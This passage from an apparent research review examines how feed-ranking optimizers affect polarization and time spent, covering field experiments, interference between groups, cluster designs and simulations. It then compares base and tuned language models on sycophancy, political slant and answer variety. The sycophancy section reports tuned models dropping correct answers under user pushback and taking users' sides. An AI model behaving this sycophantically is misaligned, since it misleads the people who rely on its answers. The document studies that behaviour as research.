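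On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, though the interval includes zero. Stray and colleagues see the similarity to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees as a sign that the findings may be replicable. But Piccardi's figure covers only warmth toward the other party, while the gap also shrinks when people cool toward their own. The estimates suggest that people warmed toward the other party about as much as they cooled toward their own, although neither change was significant separately.

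For all five rules combined, daily use reportedly fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes amount to 12 to 22 seconds a day, while average daily use was about 5.6 minutes on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X. But the combined figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rules alone, so they may not represent the other three. A simple average across the five rules is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

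The increase on X is surprising if X's ranking already maximizes the time people spend there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform must choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. However, the rule designed to find posts both parties would value cut time on X by half a minute a day.

### Who dropped out, and what happened on phones

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and 17,095 installed the extension. The 9,386 people in the analysis kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The last survey was answered by 3,739 people, or 22% of those who installed the extension and 40% of those in the analysis.

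The largest loss of participants came in the first week, when people removed the extension. The new ranking rules can't have caused this, because the extension left everyone's feed in its original order for at least the first 14 days. Losing these people limits who the results apply to, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the groups.

Stray and colleagues found no sign that the new rules drove particular kinds of people out of the study, which could have biased the comparison. Among the people in the analysis, 53% answered at least one of the two later surveys, and the rate differed by only 0.3 percentage points between those with new rules and the control group. None of the five rules had a significantly different rate. They also predicted each person's chance of answering from traits such as party, income and initial polarization, and the prediction worked about equally well in both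 groups. The effect on polarization barely changed when they included everyone who kept the extension for two days, or only those who kept it for two weeks.

These checks are reassuring, though they cover only traits that the researchers measured. The analysis also compares people's later answers with their own earlier ones, so losing more strong partisans from one group wouldn't create an effect. However, an effect could appear if one group lost more people whose feelings were about to harden, and it wouldn't take many such people to produce a difference of 0.027 SD.

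The extensions worked only in desktop browsers. Piccardi's participants were told to use X only on the web. Stray's participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and their feeds on phones stayed the same. This probably made the effect on attitudes look smaller. If a participant did half of their reading on a phone, and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing both feeds would have doubled the effect. The results for time spent are harder to interpret, because the extension couldn't record phone use. Someone who spent 22 seconds less on Facebook's website may have spent those seconds in Facebook's app.

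### Why a narrow change can succeed where a swap found nothing

Replacing the ranking with time order had no detectable effect on affective polarization in the 2020 trials. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* reports that the X experiment's researchers consider that kind of change a blunt instrument. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. A rule that moves only one kind of post is less likely to hide an effect this way. Piccardi's experiment also had no detectable effect on time spent on X, so it largely avoids the problem of separating the effects of a new mix of posts from those of lower use.

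The narrow change also removed many more hostile posts. On Facebook in 2020, time order removed only about 1.5 uncivil posts in every hundred. Piccardi recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the extension removed nearly 10 hostile posts in every hundred. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but the larger reduction probably explains part of the difference in results.

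The two experiments with extensions show that ranking can change how people feel about the other party, at least slightly. The 2020 results had left open the possibility that these feelings are too stable for any feed to change within a few months. The evidence that hostile posts are responsible is weaker. In Stray's experiment, moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down had a significant effect, while only moving bridging posts up did not, but the two effects did not differ significantly.

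### How far the existing ranking has already moved people

Hiding hostile posts could make people warmer toward the other party even if X's ranking had never made anyone colder. For example, a chronological feed might contain just as much hostility as the ranked one, and hiding it would still help. Estimating the effect of the existing ranking also requires knowing how much hostility it adds compared with an unoptimized feed, and neither experiment had a group with such a feed.

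Combining Piccardi's results with Milli's does not give a reliable estimate of the ranking's effect, because Piccardi's two experiments imply very different answers. In Milli's sample, the share of hostile political tweets was 3.1 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In Piccardi's first experiment, removing 9.7 points of hostile content made people 2.1 degrees warmer. If the effect is proportional, the 3.1 points that the ranking adds would make people about 0.7 degrees colder. In the second experiment, adding about 2.4 points made people 2.5 degrees colder, which implies an effect of about 3 degrees for the ranking.

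The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four. Both have wide margins of error, and the extension inserted some of the most hostile posts available, which may have had more effect than typical ones. Both calculations also assume that the effects of a week of exposure are a good predictor of the effects of years of it. There is reason to doubt that, because in the earlier X experiment, turning the ranking off did not undo the apparent effect of turning it on.

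Piccardi and colleagues argue that engagement-based ranking probably already amplifies hostile posts, since political posts in their data got more engagement than other posts. However, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so the data are clearer evidence that ranking favors political posts than that it favors hostile ones.

Researchers can get a proper baseline by building the feeds they compare, which the social network Bluesky allows. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady in which 2,000 users each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the reach of toxic posts and of people who post constantly.

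Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

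Because the researchers controlled both the optimizer and the baseline, they could measure what the optimizer added. But they built the optimizer to imitate the rankings on X and Meta's platforms, and they tested it on a network whose users lean left. How closely the results apply to X depends on how good the imitation was and how much users' past exposure to X's ranking matters.

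## Effects that spread beyond the randomized user

The Bluesky researchers chose the feeds of 2,000 people, but not those of everyone else on the network. Nearly all the trials so far have the same limitation.

An optimizer can affect the comparison group through reshared posts and through authors who write what the ranking promotes. A ranking model may also learn from the behavior of both groups, so one group's clicks affect what the other group sees. Companies have found evidence of all three effects, though mostly for outcomes like sharing and posting rather than political attitudes.

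In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the Chinese video app Kuaishou that encouraged people to share videos. They ran two tests at the same time, one randomizing individual users and the other randomizing whole clusters of connected users. Sharing was 7.8% higher in the treated group than in the control group in the first test, and 26.6% higher in the second. People who receive a video are more likely to share one themselves, so in the first test some of the extra sharing took place in the control group.

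Facebook's job listings provide evidence that authors respond to changes in ranking. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that gave more prominence to jobs with few applications. Facebook randomized whole commuting areas, so that an employer and most of its applicants had the same ranking. Employers in the areas with the new ranking were 17% more likely to post another job, with an interval from about 1% to 33%. A test that randomized individual job seekers couldn't have measured this effect, because each employer would have received applicants from both groups.

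### Ranking models that learn from each other's users

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when two algorithms in an experiment learn from shared data. They looked for it in a test on a large recommender system that showed more recently published content to users in some countries. People in the control countries also engaged more with recent content if their tastes overlapped strongly with those of the treated countries. The system probably learned from treated users which new items were appealing, then recommended them to similar people elsewhere. This is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues don't consider it rigorous proof.

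Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform that showed a random group of users videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had detected an unmet demand for celebrity content. If it also used this information to choose videos for the control group, comparing the two groups understates the campaign's effect.

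Shared learning matters less when the baseline is a chronological feed, because sorting posts by time involves no learning. The ranking model could still learn from chronological users' clicks, but those clicks would be a tiny part of its data if only 1% of users were on the baseline. Shared learning is a more serious problem when an experiment compares two learned rankings.

### How much of the effect disappears

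Suppose that people would be 0.10 SD more hostile if everyone had the ranked feed than if nobody had it. Of this, 0.06 SD comes from a person's own feed and 0.04 SD from the effect of ranking on everyone else. Let p be the share of the network with the ranked feed. Compared with a network that has no ranking at all:

effect on someone with the ranked feed = 0.06 + 0.04 × p

effect on someone with the baseline = 0.04 × p

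If only a small group is on the baseline, as in Twitter's holdback experiment, p is close to 1. The ranked group then gets the full effect of 0.10 SD, and the comparison group gets 40% of it, or 0.04 SD. The trial measures the difference, 0.06 SD. In this example, the result doesn't depend on the size of the groups. With half the network on each feed, the effects are 0.08 and 0.02 SD, and the difference is still 0.06 SD.

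Now suppose the whole effect comes through other people, perhaps because politicians have become more hostile in everything they post. Both groups would be 0.10 × p more hostile, and the trial's estimated effect would be zero. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around zero, because the interval accounts for chance but not for interference.

Researchers who knew that 40% of the effect reached the comparison group could correct the estimate by dividing 0.06 by 0.6. But a trial that randomizes individuals doesn't reveal this percentage, because nobody in it uses a network where no one's feed is ranked. The size of the correction depends heavily on the percentage. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what trials measure. If interference were the only reason for that gap, 90% or 95% of the effect would have to reach the comparison group.

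Interference can also make an effect look too large, if it pushes the comparison group in the opposite direction. In the invented example, a person's own ranked feed might raise hostility by 0.14 SD, while other people's angrier posts make everyone less interested in politics and lower hostility by 0.04 SD. The true effect would again be 0.10 SD, but the trial would measure 0.14 SD.

This kind of exaggeration happened in Facebook's jobs test, which aimed to increase applications to jobs that had none. Once a treated user applied to such a job, a control user's later application to it didn't count toward the control group's total. The treated group therefore gained its advantage partly by reducing the control group's total. The measured increase was 71.8% when the team randomized individuals, compared with 49.7% when it randomized commuting areas.

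The direction of symbiosis bias depends on which algorithm produces the more useful data. If a new ranking tries out many unfamiliar posts and the old one learns from the resulting data, the new ranking looks worse than it is. If the old ranking does more of this exploring, the new one looks better than it is. In the worst cases that Brennan and colleagues simulated, sharing data made an algorithm's success rate look nearly ten times too high.

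### Randomizing clusters

Assigning connected people to the same feed keeps more of the interference within each group. In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) examined a design that divides a social network into clusters of people who interact a lot and randomly assigns each cluster as a whole. In their simulations, cluster assignment and analyses that account for friends' assignments substantially reduced bias.

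Facebook often randomizes some people individually and others by cluster in the same experiment, because a difference between the two results is a sign of interference. In one test, a new reply button for Stories cut the number of emoji replies that viewers sent by about 24% under both methods. But the share of Stories creators who got any feedback fell by 0.91% with clusters and by only 0.05% with individual randomization. Individual randomization was good enough for measuring viewers' behavior but missed almost all of the effect on creators.

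Clusters contain only part of the interference. Min and colleagues divided about 370 million Kuaishou users into 73,340 clusters, and 44.7% of shares stayed within a cluster. In the hostility example, if 45% of other people's influence stayed within clusters, the estimated effect would be 0.06 + 0.45 × 0.04, or 0.078 SD, which is closer to 0.10 but still too low.

Clustering also makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster resemble each other and there are fewer units to randomize. In the jobs test, the margin of error was 5 percentage points when individuals were randomized and 18 when commuting areas were, about 3.5 times as wide. If clustering widened a survey's margin of error by the same factor, a trial with 20,000 people per group would have a margin of about 0.07 SD instead of 0.02. It would then be unlikely to detect an effect like the 0.027 SD reduction in polarization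 from the five rules that Stray tested. Researchers may therefore have to choose between precision and capturing more of the effect.

A stricter design separates creators as well as viewers, so that each group sees only posts by its own creators. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this separation alone on Snap's platform. They gave every group the same ranking and varied only how many creators' posts were available. Cutting the share of available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent viewing new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

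This happens because the best match among a few posts is usually worse than the best among many. Shen and colleagues show mathematically that this loss needn't shrink as a platform grows. If exceptionally good matches are common enough, keeping a tenth of a huge catalog lowers the quality of the best match by the same percentage as keeping a tenth of a smaller one. Both groups in an experiment lose posts, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but the result applies to a smaller platform, where a ranking has fewer posts to choose from.

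### Eight separate music charts

Some effects, such as a song becoming a hit, can only happen in a population. To study them, researchers can create several separate "worlds" that start out identical and see how differently they develop. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in Music Lab, an online experiment described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

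The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. A randomly chosen 20% of visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest equally among eight worlds, where visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

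The researchers ran two experiments of this kind, with about 700 people per world in each. In the first, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, each world listed its songs by number of downloads, most popular first. This ranking is a crude form of engagement-based ranking, though everyone who arrived in a world at the same moment saw the same list. In both experiments, the people who chose independently saw the songs in random order.

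The outcomes were properties of each world. Inequality was higher if a few songs got most of the downloads. To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated each song's share of the downloads in every world and averaged the differences between all pairs of worlds:

unpredictability of a song = average of |share in one world − share in another|

If a song gets 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributes 8 percentage points.

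In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and it was also less predictable. Both differences were larger when the page sorted songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that songs popular with the independent group rarely did very badly and its least favorite songs rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

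An ordinary trial would have missed this. If the researchers had put everyone in one world and shown a random half of them the sorted list, downloads from both halves would have added to the same counts and produced only one set of hits. The researchers couldn't have discovered that other songs might have become hits, or how much sorting had contributed.

The evidence about sorting is weaker than the evidence about social influence in general. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the first or second experiment, and recruitment changed between them. Participants were 36% female in the first and 74% female in the second. The researchers doubt that this had much effect on the findings. The design also needs a lot of people, since more than 14,000 participants produced only 16 worlds with social influence.

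In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to political opinions. In their first experiment, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans in ten worlds gave their views on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far. Seeing this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another.

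The party split among the first ten people to answer predicted the later split in the same world much better (a correlation of 0.67) than opinions in the worlds without influence did (0.18). A feed ranking that determines whose early posts people see could plausibly have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't involve a feed. Such a ranking could widen the gap between parties in every world while pushing each party in different directions in different worlds. A study that measured only the average shift to the left or right could then find no effect.

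The paper on *Yourfeed* suggests testing feed rankings in ten separate worlds. Each participant's feed would depend on what earlier participants in the same world had shared or spent time viewing, and researchers could compare how varied the content became. However, in the version the paper describes, posts have no authors and pressing "share" doesn't send a post to anyone, so the test could show how a ranking reinforces early popularity, but not how posts spread between friends or how authors adapt.

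### Simulating a national debate

Researchers can simulate a national debate, although they can't make copies of a real one. Pisani and colleagues fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. It predicts how often each user will retweet each of 75 to 90 prominent politicians and news outlets in the coming month, based on the previous month's retweets and the number of posts each account publishes.

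The exposure stage estimates what people see. Users who retweeted more last month see more posts. An account gets a larger share of a user's feed if it posts often, or if the user and people with similar habits retweeted it a lot. The engagement stage estimates how likely the user is to retweet a post after seeing it, based on the fraction of that account's posts that the user retweeted last month. For each user and account:

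expected retweets = posts seen × share of them from the account × chance of retweeting one

If someone sees 200 posts, 10% of them from one newspaper, and has a 25% chance of retweeting each one, the model predicts five retweets of that newspaper. Six adjustable parameters control these steps, and for each month Pisani and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the actual retweets.

The simulation of a chronological feed changed only the exposure stage. Each user saw posts only from accounts they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much those accounts posted. When everyone switched to this feed, the average user made 1.5 fewer retweets a month, though retweets rose in about a third of the simulations.

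Attention diversity rose in every simulation. It is based on the "effective number" of accounts a user retweets, which is 2 for someone who splits retweets equally between two accounts and about 1.5 for someone who splits them 80 to 20. The average gain was equivalent to about one more account per user. Segregation, the extent to which accounts form groups with separate audiences, fell in every simulation when all users switched and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth did.

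The model describes ordinary months fairly well. In 54 of 55 months, it predicted retweets better than the assumption that nothing would change. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's first lockdown began. Across months, the correlation between simulated and actual values was 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for attention diversity and 0.61 for segregation. Simulated differences in diversity were about half as large as real ones, so Pisani and colleagues think they have probably understated the gain.

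But a good fit to ordinary months doesn't show that the model can predict what would happen without the ranking, because Twitter was ranking feeds throughout the period. The data also contain no record of what anyone saw. The estimate of how much behavior came from the ranking and how much from people's own preferences therefore relies on retweets alone, and the result for a chronological feed depends on that estimate.

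The rise in diversity follows partly from how the model defines the two feeds. Its ranked feed favors accounts that similar users already concentrate on, and its chronological feed removes this preference, so attention spreads out. Time order also gives more space to accounts that post constantly, which could have prevented the rise. The simulated chronological feed leaves out accounts that a user follows but didn't retweet in the previous month, and users can't start retweeting a new account under either feed.

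The model may underestimate the drop in retweets, because it assumes that people keep viewing the same number of posts, whereas a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 trial. The model also leaves out all three kinds of interference: authors' posts stay fixed, one user's new behavior doesn't affect what another user sees, and the ranking doesn't learn from the switch, because each simulated month starts from the real data for the previous month. The simulation can therefore estimate an immediate change in the structure of the debate, but not how much of the ranking's effect reaches the comparison group in a trial.

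## How the outputs of base and tuned models differ

Comparisons of language models avoid the main obstacle in the feed experiments, where researchers see each person's outcome under only one feed. Anyone with access to a model before and after tuning can ask both versions the same question and compare their answers, and the first answer doesn't affect the second. Researchers have used this method to study sycophancy, political slant and the variety of answers. Getting a usable baseline is hard, though, because a base model may not answer the question at all.

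### What the ratio of two models reveals

Preference optimization usually has two goals. One is a high reward, a score for how much people would like a response. The other is to stay close to the starting model. The setting beta determines how heavily training penalizes departures from it:

objective = average of [reward − beta × log(tuned probability / starting probability)]

The average is over the tuned model's responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rewrites the objective as a constant minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the tuned model and a target. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so the best tuned model is the target itself:

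tuned probability = starting probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1.

Suppose a starting model gives two answers equally often, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. The agreeable answer's reward is higher by 1, and beta is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. With a beta of 1 it would rise to only 73%, and with a beta of 0.1 to more than 99.9%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the agreeable answer began at 10%, a beta of 0.5 would raise it to 45%, still less than half.

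Someone who knows both models' probabilities can work backwards to the reward:

reward = beta × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. In the example, the log ratio is 0.57 for the agreeable answer and −1.43 for the other. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by beta recovers the reward gap of 1. Even without knowing beta, an auditor can see which answers received higher rewards and how the reward gaps compare in size.

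Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, apply the same idea to any two models, treating their log ratio as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio gives too much weight to changes in very rare words. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 20% to 50% has a log ratio of only 0.9, although users would notice only the second change. The researchers therefore multiply each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. When they tested this measure by fine-tuning a model to favor ten words related to authority, the weighted ratio recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

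### Why real training fits the formula only loosely

The starting model in the formula is usually not the base model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, training starts from models that have already been through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses and uses no reward. The ratio between a finished assistant and its base model therefore reflects both the examples and the reward.

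Some methods also drop the penalty. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested one called SimPO, which doesn't use a starting model for comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the last training stage of OLMo 3, an open model family, has no such penalty either. Even with the penalty, the formula describes an ideal that a real model may not be able to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small beta can push training toward a very narrow set of outputs instead.

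Even a perfectly recovered reward would reflect more than human preferences. Developers usually build the reward model from another language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it inherits some of that model's values. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

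To find out which stage caused a change, researchers need copies of the model saved between training stages. Most developers don't release these, but the OLMo, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 families include them, along with most of the training data. Much of the recent evidence comes from these models.

### Sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on the published stages of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. In the second, the model is given a description of a user's background and opinions, and the score is how often it takes the user's side, with 50% as neutral. The third scores personal advice for habits such as validating the user's feelings and accepting their assumptions. The table gives simple averages across the three model families.

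| Sycophantic responses | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Sycophantic advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

For opinions and advice, most of the increase came before preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of test and model family, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples.

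Preference optimization may still be an indirect cause of sycophancy that appears earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and that those models had already been through preference optimization. The model may therefore have learned sycophancy by imitating their examples.

Preference data can also pass on sycophancy indirectly. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3's training process with pairs of responses from two "teacher" models. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the new model became. Removing flattery from the data may therefore not be enough if the model that wrote the preferred responses is more sycophantic than the other teacher. According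 to the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses, so the effect should vary with both the model and the reward.

The first row of the table is harder to interpret, because other researchers found that base models hold on to their answers quite well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 models from five families using multiple-choice questions. They read the probability of each option directly, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. This let them separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far the suggestion moved it:

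lead = log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A suggestion can switch a model's answer only if it pushes the model toward the suggested answer by at least the original answer's lead, with both measured as differences in natural log probability. Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to the right answer and 20% to the suggested one, a lead of 1.1, while its tuned version assigns them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 would switch the base model's answer but not the tuned model's. Counting switched answers would therefore make the tuned model look more independent, even though the suggestion moved both models by the same amount.

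Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and that a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable stranger's. Tuning mostly preserved which sources and wordings had more influence. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions across model families and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and its final version.

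When the researchers objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models usually kept the answer. Final models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to make models give in this way. Preference optimization then reduced the behavior in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

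The two studies may disagree about base models because they apply different kinds of pressure. Yang's simulated users moved from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, and another model judged the written replies. Yao's bare objection gave the model no new claim to defer to. A third study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), also reports a low figure for a base model. Misleading cues changed 5.3% of the answers that OLMo 2's base model otherwise got right. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 57.7%.

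Early findings conflicted on whether base models are sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that preference optimization neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

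### Political slant

In early work on political slant in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion polls, and Rozado tested closed commercial models. More recent studies compare stages of training. They mostly find that tuned models lean further left than base models, but disagree about how much of that lean comes from tuning.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put policy questions from two large surveys of American voters to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each question ten times, half with the answer options reversed, and placed each model's most common answers on the same left–right scale as the voters. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and the tuned models scored about −2.75. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the center,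 and base Llama scored −1.73. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. Results on the 2024 survey were similar.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced or greatly amplified the slant. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but a base model can do this without being moderate. A model that tended to write "Support" whatever the policy could produce the same mix, and reversing the order of the options wouldn't reveal this tendency.

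*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) included negated and reversed versions of its 239 policy statements to guard against models giving the same answer regardless of what a statement said. The researchers also varied the wording and instructions and sampled repeatedly, collecting 2,160 answers per statement. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly, and its stance was not statistically significant in two of the eight policy areas.

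The training data fit this pattern. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data. Across policy areas, the model's stances correlated strongly with those in the data at every stage (0.91 or higher), though this doesn't prove that the data caused the model's stances.

A base model may show a weak preference partly because it often fails to respond to the question. Suppose a model responds to the question half the time, choosing the liberal side in 75% of those cases, and answers at random the other half. Its slant, measured as the liberal share of all answers minus the conservative share, is 25 points. If tuning only taught it to respond to every question, its slant would double to 50 points with no change in what it favors.

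*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduces this problem by showing the models example answers first. The Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers without these examples. With examples, tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions and reversed the direction of the slant on several. In a larger study of prompt wording, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues collected 88,110 answers from 11 models using 30 versions of each prompt. Tuned models generally leaned further left, but the measurements were often unstable.

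Bhatia and colleagues trained models themselves, so they could change the training examples while keeping the base model the same. They started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and measured stances on 550 value-laden questions throughout training. On immigration, fine-tuning a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on an artificial dataset of tasks hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points. The political effect of tuning therefore depends on the training examples.

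Preference optimization usually changed these stances less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets tend to take similar stances. In the formula's terms, the reward gap between stances is almost zero, which leaves little to amplify. When they built a dataset with a clear gap, preference optimization could reshape the stances.

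### Variety of answers

Tuned models also give less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues gave OLMo 3 models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested moral questions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

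| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training stages with different data. Two other models wrote all the examples for Think's supervised fine-tuning, which may explain its larger early loss of variety. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety by training on a broader mix of data. A third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's variety. Different earlier studies attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or the reward step, but these results suggest that the data matter at least as much as the method.

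The narrowing is easy to miss because the wording can become more varied even as the answers become more alike in meaning. Across tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though a judging model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. On one programming test, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. A base model's variety is therefore not always worth keeping. The size of the loss is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers used the same randomness setting for all models, and it was lower than the one recommended for the base model.

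### Whether a base model is unoptimized

A base model's answers are hard to interpret because it is optimized to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that presents a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may follow a question with a wrong answer because that is a plausible next line. Its output isn't necessarily an attempt to be right, so a base model that changes its answer after an objection hasn't necessarily given in.

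Results also depend heavily on the prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent base-model responses. This was reasonable, but the base and tuned scores may therefore be based on different mixes of questions.

Recent base models have often been trained on assistant-style text as well. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that developers increasingly use questions with answers and instructions with responses in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and tuning. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models go through mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), including records of AI agents at work. Some researchers have stopped separating pretraining from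 tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes pretraining a model only on instructions and answers, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a single-stage recipe that builds instruction following into the pretraining data.

Base models may also have been trained on writing by tuned models, because ordinary web text now contains a lot of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this can't be ruled out for base models like Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative. The problem resembles interference in the feed experiments, because a base model that has learned from the output of models tuned for approval already shows part of the effect of that tuning. The comparison will then probably understate the effect.

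The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In Yang's first test, SmolLM3 dropped 65.9% of its correct answers as a base model, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was therefore 12.5 percentage points lower than in the base model but 28.9 points higher than after mid-training.

### Getting a base model to answer

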